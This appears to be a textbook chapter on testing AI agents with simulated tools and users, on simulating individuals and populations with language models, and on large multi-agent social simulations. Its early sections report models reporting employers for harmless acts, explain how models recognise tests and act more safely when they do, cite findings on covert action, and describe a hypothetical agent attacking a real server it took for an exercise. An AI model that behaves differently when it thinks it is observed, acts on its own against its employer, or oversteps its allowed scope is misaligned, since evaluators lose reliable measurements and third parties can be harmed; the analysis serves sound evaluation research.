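τ-bench simulates the customer but uses ordinary code for the shop. Writing that code takes time, and nobody wants to build a working bank just to find out whether an agent would empty an account. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, introduced ToolEmu, in which a language model invents the tools' outputs. It receives a description of each tool and the agent's latest action, and writes what the tool would return. An adversarial version looks for circumstances in which a careless action would do damage. Another model then judges whether the agent behaved safely.

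Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found could really happen. That is a good rate for a tool that searches for failures, since a developer can read them and discard the other three in ten. The results would be a poor basis for estimating how often an agent causes harm, because ToolEmu's adversarial version chooses unusually dangerous situations.

Anthropic's Petri, released in 2025, automates more of the work. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as a request to find out whether the model will deceive its employer. An auditor model then makes up the setting, plays the people in it and writes the tools' replies. It can also go back to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model reads the transcripts and scores them for worrying behaviour. Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models, using 111 instructions. Some models tried to report an employer for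 plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets. They seem to have reacted to the familiar outline of a story about corporate crime, regardless of whether anyone was being hurt.

The tools' replies are predictions, like a language world model's, so errors can build up in the same way. Suppose an auditor invents a company's accounts, and the ledger dates a transfer two days before the account was opened. The agent may conclude that the records are fake and behave as it would in a test. Or it may believe they are real and report a fraud, and the judge may then count a sensible reaction to an impossible record as a fault. In both cases, the rest of the transcript is weak evidence of what the agent would do with real accounts. Petri's second version, from 2026, added measures to make its scenarios harder to recognise as tests.

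### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that its present situation is a test. It is an inference about a hidden part of the state, much as Ines infers from Paul's headphones what he can hear, and the same rule applies:

P(test | clues) ∝ P(clues | test) × P(test)

Suppose an agent considers a test and a real job equally likely, and a customer's first message contains a name, an email address, an order number and a complete request. If 60% of simulated customers write such a message and 20% of real ones do, the probability of a test rises from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. These figures are made up, but they show how the gap between simulated and real users can give the agent evidence that it is being tested. The gap also changes how hard the task is.

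In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would give 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

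A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, just as models that knew Mary could not see the mould still predicted that she would report it. Researchers can check without asking by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI found that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over one training run. They also report evidence that recognising a test makes a model less likely to act covertly. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, so these counts are likely to be too low.

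The effect on a measured rate is simple to calculate. If a behaviour occurs in a share u of the cases that the model takes to be real and a share r of those it recognises as tests, and it recognises a share q of the tests, then

measured rate = (1 − q) × u + q × r

Suppose a model shows the behaviour in 4% of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests and 1% of those it does, and it recognises half of them. The measured rate is then 2.5%, but the rate in real use would be 4% if the model took every real case to be real. If a later model recognises 90% of the tests and is otherwise the same, the measured rate falls to 1.3%, and a developer would see an improvement of nearly half even though the model's conduct had not changed.

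Counting only the runs in which the model showed no sign of recognising the test helps, but the model may have recognised some of those tests without saying so. Suppose the model recognises 50 of 100 tests and mentions it in 25, and that it misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognises and 4% of those it doesn't. The 75 runs with no mention include 25 in which it recognised the test, so the rate among them is (50 × 4% + 25 × 1%) / 75, or 3%. The runs that a model fails to recognise may also be simpler, with less that can go wrong. Recognition can also make behaviour worse. A model that thinks it is in a game may take risks that it would otherwise avoid, which makes the measured rate too high.

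### Taking a live system for a simulation

An agent can also make the opposite error and treat a real system as a simulated one. It has some reason to, since much of its training may have taken place in simulated settings. Suppose it starts 95% sure that a given setting is simulated, then notices something twice as likely in a real system as in a simulated one. The odds of a simulation halve from 19:1 to 9.5:1, so the agent is still about 90% sure. Real systems also contain oddities that look like a test designer's mistakes, such as a customer named Test Test, a password of "password" or a file nobody has opened for nine years.

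This error is especially dangerous in security tests, because the agent's task is to break into systems. In a made-up case, a developer tells an agent to attack a practice network, but a wrong setting leaves the network connected to the internet. The agent finds a real company's server with a weak password. It carries on, because its instructions describe an exercise and a weak password is what a designer would plant in one. Its reasoning may be sound given what it was told, and a judge reading the transcript could well score the run as a success.

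Mistaking a real system for a simulation does much more harm than the reverse. An agent that treats a practice server as real loses a little time by stopping to ask whether the server is part of the exercise. An agent that is justifiably 95% sure it is in a simulation will still damage a real system one time in twenty if it acts on that belief. So it makes sense for an agent to behave as though its actions have real effects unless someone in a position to know has told it otherwise.

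Even that can fail, as it did in the example, where the developer described the network incorrectly. Developers can protect the company's server, whatever the agent believes, by cutting the practice network off from the internet and checking the connection from outside before each run.

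## How accurately models simulate particular people and populations

A simulated customer in τ-bench only has to behave like a customer, not like a particular one. When a simulation represents a particular person, researchers can ask that person the same questions and measure how closely the simulated answers match the individual's as well as the population's. Both kinds of accuracy depend on what information the model has about the people it simulates.

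### From a few demographic facts to a life story

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) turned real survey respondents' demographic details, such as race, gender, age and politics, into short first-person descriptions and had a language model answer in those people's place. They called the results "silicon samples". Dahiya (2026), in *Mind the Gaps*, points out that the study matched the opinions of whole subgroups but did not check whether each simulated person agreed with the real one. Demographics remain popular because anyone can take them from a census or an existing survey. But two people with the same demographic details get the same description, so the model cannot tell them apart.

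Richer descriptions of a person include a paragraph they write about themselves, their answers to a long survey, and the transcript of a long interview. These all go into the model's prompt, whereas fine-tuning trains the model further on people's actual answers.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested all of these methods on the same 1,052 US adults. Joon Sung Park also led the Smallville study. The original 2024 version used GPT-4o, and the current version, from November 2026, uses Claude Opus 5.5.

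In the summer of 2024, each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer. The interviewer followed a shortened script from the American Voices Project, which asks for a person's life story and then asks about health, money, policing, religion and other topics. A language model added about 82 follow-up questions per interview to the 99 scripted ones. Participants then completed the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, along with a personality questionnaire, five economic games for real money and five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, so the researchers could measure test-retest agreement.

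These simulations are simpler than Smallville's agents because they have no memory stream, retrieval or plans. The model receives only a prompt with all the material about the person and up to four questions. The GPT-4o version also included notes on each person written from the viewpoint of several social sciences. Park and colleagues dropped the notes for Opus 5.5 because they made no difference.

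An interview can reveal the answer to a survey question, so the researchers removed 27 GSS questions that nearly repeated something in the interview script, leaving 150. When they used a person's survey answers to describe that person to the model, they withheld the answer it had to predict.

| Basis of the prediction | Correct GSS answers | Share of the distance from guessing to retest |
|---|---|---|
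| The sample's commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The same, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 79% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The last column is (accuracy − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3). For the interview and survey answers together, that is 13.5 / 20.2, or 67%.

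The starting point is slightly unfair to the simulations because it uses the sample's most common answers, which can only be learned by surveying the sample. Using those from the public 2022 GSS instead gave 56.3% on the 132 questions where this was possible. Demographics may therefore help a little more than the table suggests.

Retest agreement isn't a strict upper limit on a model's accuracy either. Suppose Ines answers a question yes 80% of the time and no otherwise. Two of her answers would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicted yes would be right 80% of the time.

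### Why the 2024 version reported 85%

The headline result of the 2024 version was that simulations based on interviews were 85% as accurate as participants' own retests. This figure is the simulations' accuracy divided by the participants' retest agreement. By the same calculation, a method that ignores individual differences and gives everyone the most common answer scores 75% (59.3 / 79.5).

The current version lets us compare the two measures on the same simulations. Given the interview, GPT-4o answered 65.6% of the 150 questions correctly. That is a ratio of 83%, but it covers only 31% of the distance from the guessing score to the retest score. Opus 5.5 has a ratio of 88% and covers 50% of that distance.

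Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) had objected in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that the 85% was hard to judge without knowing how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. Their objection had merit, since Opus 5.5's accuracy with interviews rose by 2.9 percentage points when Park and colleagues put the 27 overlapping questions back.

### What the model gets from an interview

Some of the remaining answers were still in the transcripts. Opus 5.5 read the full interviews of 200 participants and judged that they stated the answers to 10.5% of the GSS questions and stated or implied the answers to 41.4%. As an example of an implied answer, one participant had been on disability for about 17 years, so they were unlikely to report having a supervisor at work. The interviews stated or implied the answers to 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour but only 24% of those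 about social and moral attitudes. On questions where the interview gave no clear basis for an answer, the interview-based simulations still scored about 5 points higher than those given only demographics, and Park and colleagues can't fully explain why.

The exact wording of the interview mattered little. Accuracy was 68.7% with bullet-point summaries of the transcripts and 69.4% with the full text. Removing a random 80% of the transcript reduced accuracy only to 67.1%. This suggests that a much shorter interview might be enough, though a random fifth of a two-hour interview touches on more subjects than an interview that ends after 24 minutes.

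Survey answers help in a different way, because surveys often include questions closely related to the one the model has to answer. For example, when the model has to predict someone's view of sex before marriage, it is given the same person's view of sex between young teenagers. Survey answers were better for predicting attitudes, and interviews were better for predicting answers about work, religion, class and well-being, so combining them helped.

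*InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit et al., 2026) collected an average of 11.5 hours of interviews with each of 1,000 public figures and tested simulations of 100 of them. GPT-4.1 answered 85.9% of multiple-choice questions about them correctly when given only their names, and 89.3% when given 1,000 of their earlier interview answers. The gain was small because the model had already learned so much about these people in training, which isn't true of most people.

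With 1,000 answers in the prompt, the simulated person contradicted known facts less often than with the 100 most relevant ones, but all three judge models rated its personality as less like the real person's. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned an open model on the interviews. It learned people's style of speaking but got more facts wrong than a model that had the interviews in its prompt.

Park and colleagues also compared their simulations with decision trees, an older statistical method, which they trained to predict each GSS answer from a participant's demographics and other survey answers. The trees reached 72.6%, almost the same as Opus 5.5 with interviews and surveys, but they needed 841 other people's answers to the question they were predicting. With 100 people's answers they reached 66.9%, and with 25 only 57.6%. A language model is therefore most useful for a question that few people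 have answered yet. Once several hundred people have answered it, a conventional model does about as well and costs less.

### Personality and money

The average correlation between simulated and real Big Five personality scores was 0.73 for simulations based on demographics and 0.86 for those based on interviews and surveys, compared with 0.95 when people retook the test. These correlations are calculated across the five traits within each person, so they overstate how well the simulations distinguish between people. If nearly everyone scores higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, a single generic profile will correlate well with most people's scores without showing who is more agreeable than whom.

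On a scale from 1 to 5, simulations based on demographics were off by an average of 0.65 points, no better than predicting the sample average for everyone. Using interviews and surveys together reduced the error to 0.47. People's own answers differed by 0.30 when they were retested.

Richer descriptions did not improve predictions in the economic games, where participants divided $5 with a stranger, played both sides of the Trust Game, contributed to a shared pot and played a Prisoner's Dilemma. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on demographics had an average error of 0.27, and those based on interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29. Predicting the sample average for each game gave an error of 0.28. When participants repeated the games, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21 on average.

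None of the transcripts stated how the person would play, and the model identified a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. Their result fits the earlier finding by Mannekote and colleagues that models predicted personality would affect trust far more than it did among the characters they played.

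### Eight distortions

A simulation can predict individuals fairly accurately and still misrepresent the group. Suppose 70 of 100 people with similar histories say yes to a question. A model that answers yes for all of them is right 70 times, but none of its simulated people say no. A model that says yes at random 70% of the time reproduces the split but is right only about 58 times (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). Predicting each person's most likely answer therefore tends to make the simulated group too uniform.

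Park and colleagues measured eight such distortions, most of which earlier studies had found in simulations based on demographics.

| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey | Fine-tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Spread relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Distance between sets of answers (steps on the answer scale) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0 |
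| Average correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Variation along a single dimension | 43% | 24% | 21% | 14% |
| Correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Excess of profitable play in games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.013 |

The first row shows how far the simulated average for a question was from the real one. The second shows that demographic simulations had only 70% of the spread found among people. The third compares the whole pattern of answers, showing how far the simulated answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to match the real ones.

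The next three rows concern how answers fit together. People's answers were only weakly related, with an average correlation of 0.12 (ignoring sign), compared with 0.36 for demographic simulations. A single underlying dimension accounted for 43% of the variation in the simulations' answers, compared with 14% for people, and the simulations' attitudes followed their political ideology about twice as closely. Many real conservatives hold a few liberal opinions, but simulated conservatives do so less often. These three measures probably reflect much the same tendency, so the table shows fewer than eight separate faults.

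The seventh distortion was that simulations exaggerated effects in the psychology experiments. Researchers often express an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation. Demographic simulations exaggerated d by a median factor of 8.2, and simulations based on interviews and surveys by 4.9. This is partly because simulated responses vary too little. Halving the standard deviation doubles d even when the difference between the groups is correct.

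Because of this error, a study planned from the simulations would have too few participants. The number needed to detect an effect is roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the effect size, so exaggerating d by a factor of 4.9 would leave the study with about 1/24 of the participants it needs. The five effects ranked in much the same order in the simulations as in people, with a correlation of 0.92, but five experiments are too few to make that correlation reliable. One of the experiments tested whether people are more willing to harm a stranger described in dehumanising terms. Human participants showed no significant effect, but demographic simulations showed a significant effect in the direction the original study had reported, and simulations based on surveys alone showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

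The last row measures what Park and colleagues call hyper-rationality. For each game, they found the choice that would have earned a player the most against the real participants, then measured how much further the simulations' choices leaned towards it than people's did. The figure for people is the difference between their own two rounds. Richer descriptions did not change this distortion.

"Hyper-rational" is a questionable name for it, though. Simulations with interviews and surveys put 56% of their money into the shared pot, compared with 74% for people, and contributing less does earn more in that game. But they also sent less in the Trust Game, 52% compared with 68%, even though sending everything would have earned more because partners returned 47% of the tripled amount, or about $1.41 for each dollar sent. Without a description of a person, Opus 5.5 sent half its money in the Trust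 Game, put half into the shared pot and always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The simulations may have been staying close to these defaults rather than calculating what would earn more. Interviews and surveys did make cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma more realistic, reducing it from 98% to 70%, close to people's 64%. The measure doesn't capture this improvement because cooperating more often than people do is an unprofitable departure from their behavior.

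Combining interviews and surveys closed between 46% and 64% of the gap on the other seven measures. Fine-tuning closed more, but its seemingly perfect score on experimental effects comes from training on other participants' responses to the same experiments. That score is therefore little evidence of how well the model would predict the results of a new experiment.

Park and colleagues list further limits. All the main results come from one closed model, which its developer may change, and GPT-4o's answers had shown little loss of spread when it was given demographics. All participants spoke English and lived in the United States. The researchers registered their main tests in advance, but not the survey-based, combined and fine-tuned simulations or the distortion measures. They don't claim that simulated answers can replace human ones.

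### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

A digital twin is a simulation of a particular person built from detailed data about them. Peng and colleagues tested twins built from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects including hiring by algorithm, misinformation, luxury goods and privacy. Of those invited, 1,784 took part, and GPT-4.1 generated their twins' answers.

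For a single answer, Peng and colleagues define accuracy as

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

They also calculated the correlation between people's scores and their twins' scores across participants, which shows whether people with higher scores tend to have twins with higher scores.

| Description given to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
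| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Twins built from 500 answers about a person were no more accurate than twins built from 14 demographic facts. Their correlation was higher, but at 0.197, it meant the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation among people (0.197²).

Accuracy measures how close each twin's answer is to the person's, while correlation measures how well the twins' answers track differences between people, so one can improve without the other. Suppose Ines rates her sense of lacking control at 2 out of 7 and Paul rates his at 4. If both twins answer 3, each is one point off. If Ines's twin answers 3 and Paul's answers 5, each is still one point off, but the twins are in the right order. A marketer who wants to know which customers are more likely to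 buy would prefer the second pair.

The twins also did poorly as a group. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their averages were typically off by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues estimate is roughly as precise as asking ten people.

Some of the twins' mistakes came from having knowledge that people lack. On questions with correct answers, they tended to answer perfectly where people made errors. They also reproduced a well-known experiment on defaults, in which people tend to keep the preselected option, but did not show the effect in a new experiment of the same kind. The published result was probably in their training data. Testing twins only against famous experiments would therefore make them look more accurate than they are.

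These results look far worse than those of Park and colleagues, and a better model explains only part of the difference. GPT-4o was older than GPT-4.1, but interviews and surveys raised its GSS accuracy by 12 points over demographics. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no version had a correlation above 0.232. The test questions seem a more likely cause. A person's views on religion or politics predict their other GSS answers well, but personality scores are little help in predicting whether someone will share a particular article. This could also explain why Park and colleagues saw no gain from richer descriptions in the economic games.

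Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) found in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* that closely related data also helped in Europe. They simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain, using either seven demographic facts or about 175 answers from a survey on health, ageing and retirement. With demographics alone, the simulated answers clustered around the average and included too few mistakes and "don't know" replies on financial knowledge questions. Using the survey answers reduced both problems but didn't eliminate them.

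Garzón and colleagues also tried to repeat an American study of retirement saving, this time with simulated Americans. In both kinds of simulation, people saved more if they knew about finance, tolerated risk or thought about the future. Only the simulations with survey answers showed that these three factors affect one another's influence, which was central to the original study. Even in these simulations, some effects had the wrong size or direction.

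### Training on human answers

Fine-tuning changes which answers a model predicts people will give, and the result depends on the training data. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on some participants' answers and tested it on the others. When the model was given interviews and surveys as descriptions of the participants, training raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. With demographics alone, it reached only 62.2% after training. Learning how people in general answer a question evidently does not make up for a lack of information about the individual.

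Training can also make a model better at simulating the group but worse at predicting individuals, or the reverse. In work Dahiya cites on human responses to experiments, matching the overall distribution of answers more closely made individual predictions less accurate, as the example of the 70 people who say yes would lead us to expect.

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Llama model on Psych-101, a large collection of human results from psychological experiments, and described the result as a foundation model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) disputes this description, arguing that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, since it proposes no mechanism by which people reach their choices. Centaur could probably fit any data with enough regularity, including data that no human produced. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system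 that thinks and one that doesn't could produce the same outputs, so matching human outputs can't show whether Centaur thinks. On this view, Centaur's supporters assume functionalism, the doctrine that a mind is defined by what it does, without defending it.

A model's lack of a theory of the mind matters little to someone who only wants to forecast answers, unless conditions change. Past regularities may then no longer hold, and the model doesn't explain why people chose as they did. Centaur did worse than GPT when Peng and colleagues used it to run their twins. They suspect the older Llama model that Centaur is built on or the format of their questions, among other possible reasons, so the result is weak evidence against training on experiments in general.

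In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) simulated groups rather than individuals. He trained an open model on more than 12 million published results for groups in about 40 European countries, such as the answers of women aged 25 to 34 to a particular question. The model starts from the national result and predicts how a group's result differs from it. Imam measures error as the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the real result. If a model predicts 50% yes and 50% no and the real result is 55% yes and 45% no, the error is 5%.

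On new questions, mostly from surveys it had trained on, the fine-tuned model's average error was 4.5%, compared with 5.6% when assuming that every group answers like its country as a whole and 5.1% for a simple statistical model of group differences. On familiar opinion surveys, the fine-tuned model predicted the direction of group differences correctly 84.3% of the time, as often as Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 and more often than the statistical model (76.8%).

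The model was less accurate further from its training data. On a set of questions with wording it had never seen, its error was 4.7%, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5. For recent surveys that mostly repeated old questions, adding each group's last known difference from the national figure to the new national figure gave a smaller error (4.1%) than the model did (4.6%). A planner who has last year's survey may get more accurate estimates from that calculation.

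### Which groups a simulation gets wrong

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) described two ways in which language models misrepresent identity groups. According to Dahiya's summary, models asked to speak as a member of a group more often express what outsiders think of that group than what its members say about themselves. This misportrayal affects marginalised groups most. Models also flatten groups by portraying their members as too alike.

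The 1,052-person study gives some measure of the second failure. Simulations based on people's self-written paragraphs agreed with one based only on demographics on 75% of answers, but with the actual person on 60%, so the model had in effect replaced the person with a stereotype. Simulations based on interviews and surveys agreed with the demographic version on 69% of answers and with the person on 73%.

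Accuracy also varied between groups. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for political moderates and for people with more education and higher incomes. In Park and colleagues' data, richer descriptions narrowed some of the gaps. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted levels of education fell from 6.9 points with demographics to 2.7 with interviews and surveys, and the gap by political ideology fell from 7.9 to 5.2. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9, and interviews alone widened the gap between racial groups by 1.8 points.

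These gaps arise partly because the least accurately simulated participants, such as those who had not finished high school, also changed their own answers most between the two rounds. Only about 24 participants (2.3%) had not finished high school, against a recruitment target of 10.6%, so the study provides little evidence about them. A model that is equally accurate for two groups could still misportray one of them. For example, it could get 70% of answers right for both but make random mistakes about one and insulting mistakes about the other.

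### Personal data and commercial claims

The personal details that make a simulation of someone more accurate also make the data sensitive. Park and colleagues warned participants that complete anonymity would be hard to achieve and that later models might infer more from an interview than current ones can. For 25 years, participants can ask the researchers to remove their data. The consent terms also allow the interviews and the simulations built from them to be used only for academic research.

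*InterviewSim* simulates public figures using interviews they gave to journalists and other hosts for other purposes. Li and colleagues used only public recordings and have withheld the names, data and simulated people to prevent misuse. Imam presents group statistics as a way to avoid the need for interviews and consent. This protects individuals, but Imam acknowledges that predictions from these statistics can still reinforce stereotypes if someone applies them to a particular person.

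Companies already sell such simulations. Peng and colleagues report that Simile, a startup that grew out of the 2024 version of the 1,052-person study, raised $100 million, and that its competitor Aaru raised money at a headline valuation of $1 billion. Three of the study's authors cofounded Simile, a fourth holds equity in it, and a fifth cofounded another simulation company, Prior Foundry. They designed the study and collected the data before either company existed, but revised it afterwards. The study provides evidence for a method but doesn't test anything Simile sells.

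Semilattice, Dahiya's company, claims that its Anacreon model achieves a state-of-the-art score of 0.775 on the accuracy measure that Peng and colleagues used. Anacreon simulates small merchants from text they have written in public. The score is hard to interpret without a baseline. GPT-4.1 scored 0.734 in Peng and colleagues' studies with no information about any individual, but the questions were different, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Semilattice also used a language model to turn the merchants' writing into survey questions with known answers, so a high score doesn't show that a merchant would give the same answers on a real questionnaire.

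Imam's model is also a commercial product. His company, Bineric AI, keeps the weights, the training data and the names of its sources private. He and Dahiya each tested their own company's model. Peng and colleagues, who work at universities, provide an outside check on the general approach, but they tested twins they built themselves rather than a product that a client can buy.

Imam has forecast how riders will respond to a planned metro closure that would delay about 28,300 residents. A standard planning rule predicts that 9.3% of affected riders will change their behaviour. Starting from that rule, his model predicts 11.8%, with a larger response among people under 40. Without the rule, it predicted 45%. Imam has published a digital fingerprint of the forecast, which will reveal any later change to it, and plans to score it against what riders do.

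## What happens when many agents interact

A simulated survey combines answers that agents give separately, but in a simulated society one agent's output becomes part of another agent's prompt, so opinions and mistakes can spread. News of Isabella's party spread this way in a simulation of 25 agents. Researchers now run similar simulations with thousands or millions of agents to study rumours, polarisation and cooperation.

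### Assembling a society

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator of the social networks X and Reddit that can hold up to a million agents. To set up an experiment, a researcher must choose the population, the links between its members, a schedule, a rule for who sees what, and a measure of the outcome.

Yang and colleagues studied how rumours spread using 198 real cases from X, each involving 100 to 700 users. They copied these users' profiles, earlier posts and follow links. For larger populations, they kept 196 real users with many followers and had a language model generate the rest. They drew age, personality and profession independently, so unlikely combinations, such as a nineteen-year-old judge, can appear too often. The generated users follow the well-known ones based on shared interests.

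Each agent has 24 numbers, one for each hour of the day, that give its probability of being active. A step of the simulation represents three minutes. On the simulated X, an active agent sees popular posts from accounts it follows, plus posts from strangers that match its interests. On the simulated Reddit, posts compete on a "hot score":

h = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) × (t − t₀) / 45,000

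Here u and d are the numbers of upvotes and downvotes, t is the time of posting in seconds, and t₀ is a fixed starting date. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post with a net 10 upvotes ranks level with a post 12.5 hours older that has a net 100. The agent then chooses among actions such as reposting, commenting, following someone or doing nothing.

Yang and colleagues compared each simulated rumour with the real one on the number of users it reached, the length of its longest chain and its greatest breadth at any distance from the source. The typical error was about 30%. Reach and breadth were about right on average, but the chains were too short, which Yang and colleagues attribute to their simplified feed and thin user profiles.

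Piao and colleagues introduced AgentSociety, a simulation of a city, in 2025. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, it has over 10,000 agents that move around, work and spend money. The researchers used it to study polarisation, inflammatory messages, a universal basic income and a hurricane, and report that the outcomes agreed with real-world findings.

### What larger populations add

In their largest experiment, Yang and colleagues had well-known users post four true news stories and four false versions of them to a million ordinary agents. On every topic, more of the agents' later posts resembled the false version than the true one. The run took up to a week on 24 graphics processors, even though each ordinary agent had only a 1% chance of being active at each of 60 steps. If those chances were independent, about 55% of the ordinary agents were never active and only 12% were active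 more than once.

*S²-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built 500 million household personas from survey data and used 12 million of them in one experiment. Each household decided whether to postpone a purchase or borrow for it, once under each of two sets of financial conditions. A program then calculated the household's cash and debts for twelve months. The 24 million decisions took just under four hours on 14 processors because a small specialised model made them.

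The accounting helps because a household can't forget a loan. But each household has its own ledger, so no household's choice affects another's. On questions with known answers, the model was right 74.6% of the time, compared with 71.8% for always giving the most common answer.

Another way to save computation is to replace the language model with a simpler model. Light Society, the system in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), uses small neural networks trained to copy the language model's decisions. *APS* (2026) warns that dropping the language model changes the rule by which agents act, and that treating similar agents as a group can lose the unusual ones.

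*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) tested simple statistical substitutes for the agents on 9,455 recorded simulations. In each simulation, 32 agents influenced one another's opinions over eight rounds. Giving the substitutes the opinions of an agent's neighbours improved their predictions of that agent's next opinion in all 16 settings. Whether it also improved their forecasts for the group depended on which questions and networks were new to them. As with a simulated terminal, accurate predictions of single steps don't guarantee an accurate run.

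### What "emergent" would have to mean

In a simulation with language models, a result nobody programmed may still come from the personas, the instructions or the training data. Researchers often call a result emergent just because nobody programmed it, which is too weak a standard for these models.

Suppose Ines's town has 100 residents, and after a week of conversation 80 of them want to close the high street to cars. If 78 already wanted this when asked alone on the first day, the conversations barely changed the total. If only 50 did, and the same personas with different friendships end with 20 in favour instead of 80, the result depends on who talks to whom.

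An emergent result is therefore informative if it disappears when the agents can't interact, but persists when the researcher rewords the instructions and removes persona lines that effectively state the outcome. Training data are harder to rule out as the source of the result. One test is to change the setting so that the textbook finding would be the wrong answer.

Two OASIS experiments differ in how well they meet this standard. In one, 196 agents discussed whether a writer called Halen should risk attempting a great novel. Their advice became more conservative over 80 steps, which Yang and colleagues interpret as group polarisation. But the prompts had already given the agents conservative views, and Yang and colleagues compared the agents' later advice with their own first answers. A comparison with agents that had the same prompts but never talked would have shown how much the conversation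 contributed.

The other experiment was based on a study of real users by Muchnik and colleagues. Each comment on the simulated Reddit started with one like, one dislike or neither, so a difference in final scores should come from that first vote. After an initial like, the agents behaved much as people had. After an initial dislike, people pushed the score back up, while the agents tended to follow the dislike. This experiment is the more informative of the two because the human results made it possible to detect such an error.

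### When the persona contains the outcome

Several simulated social networks have split into hostile camps regardless of the feed algorithm, which makes social media look very hard to improve. *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Michailidis and Santos, 2026) tested whether the agents' personas caused the split.

The researchers put 500 agents, running on GPT-4o-mini, on a network like Twitter for 5,000 steps, and repeated each version ten times. The personas came from a survey of American voters. For example, the persona of a respondent who had rated Joe Biden above 90 out of 100 contained the statement "You love Joe Biden". Half of each agent's feed came from accounts it followed, and the other half favoured the opposing party. After reposting a message, an agent read the biography of the message's author and decided whether to follow that account.

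Michailidis and Santos removed the lists of loves and hates, then also the party, then also the past vote. Agents kept their general political leaning and their views on which problems mattered. The outcome was the E-I index:

EI = (E − I) / (E + I)

E is the number of links between the parties and I is the number within them, so −1 means complete segregation. Removing the statements from the public biographies made no significant difference, but removing them from the agents' own prompts significantly increased links between the parties. Partisan agents also lost much of their small advantage in reposts.

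Much of the segregation therefore came from a few lines of text about whom each agent loved and hated. Michailidis and Santos argue that the model follows such lines as if they were instructions. Real people gave those survey answers too, yet in an earlier study 20–33% of partisan following on Twitter crossed party lines, while agents with full personas formed almost no such links. The results are preliminary and come from one small model. They also don't show that the shorter personas are right, since deleting lines until the network looks realistic would just be another way to build in the desired outcome.

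### Checking the agents before the society

*Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (Münker, Schwager and Rettinger, 2025) proposes checking the parts of a simulation before the whole. In its framework, one function describes how each user responds to what they read, and another describes how the network selects what they see. Each function's error can be measured against real data, and the paper recommends reporting both errors alongside any finding about the whole network.

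They tested the first function on political posts and replies from X in early 2023. A small Llama model wrote posts as particular politicians and replies as particular users, either from examples in its prompt or after fine-tuning. BLEU measures, from 0 to 1, how much the wording overlaps with what the person really wrote.

| Task | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| English posts | 0.015 | 0.085 |
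| English replies | 0.019 | 0.239 |
| German posts | 0.009 | 0.025 |
| German replies | 0.005 | 0.021 |

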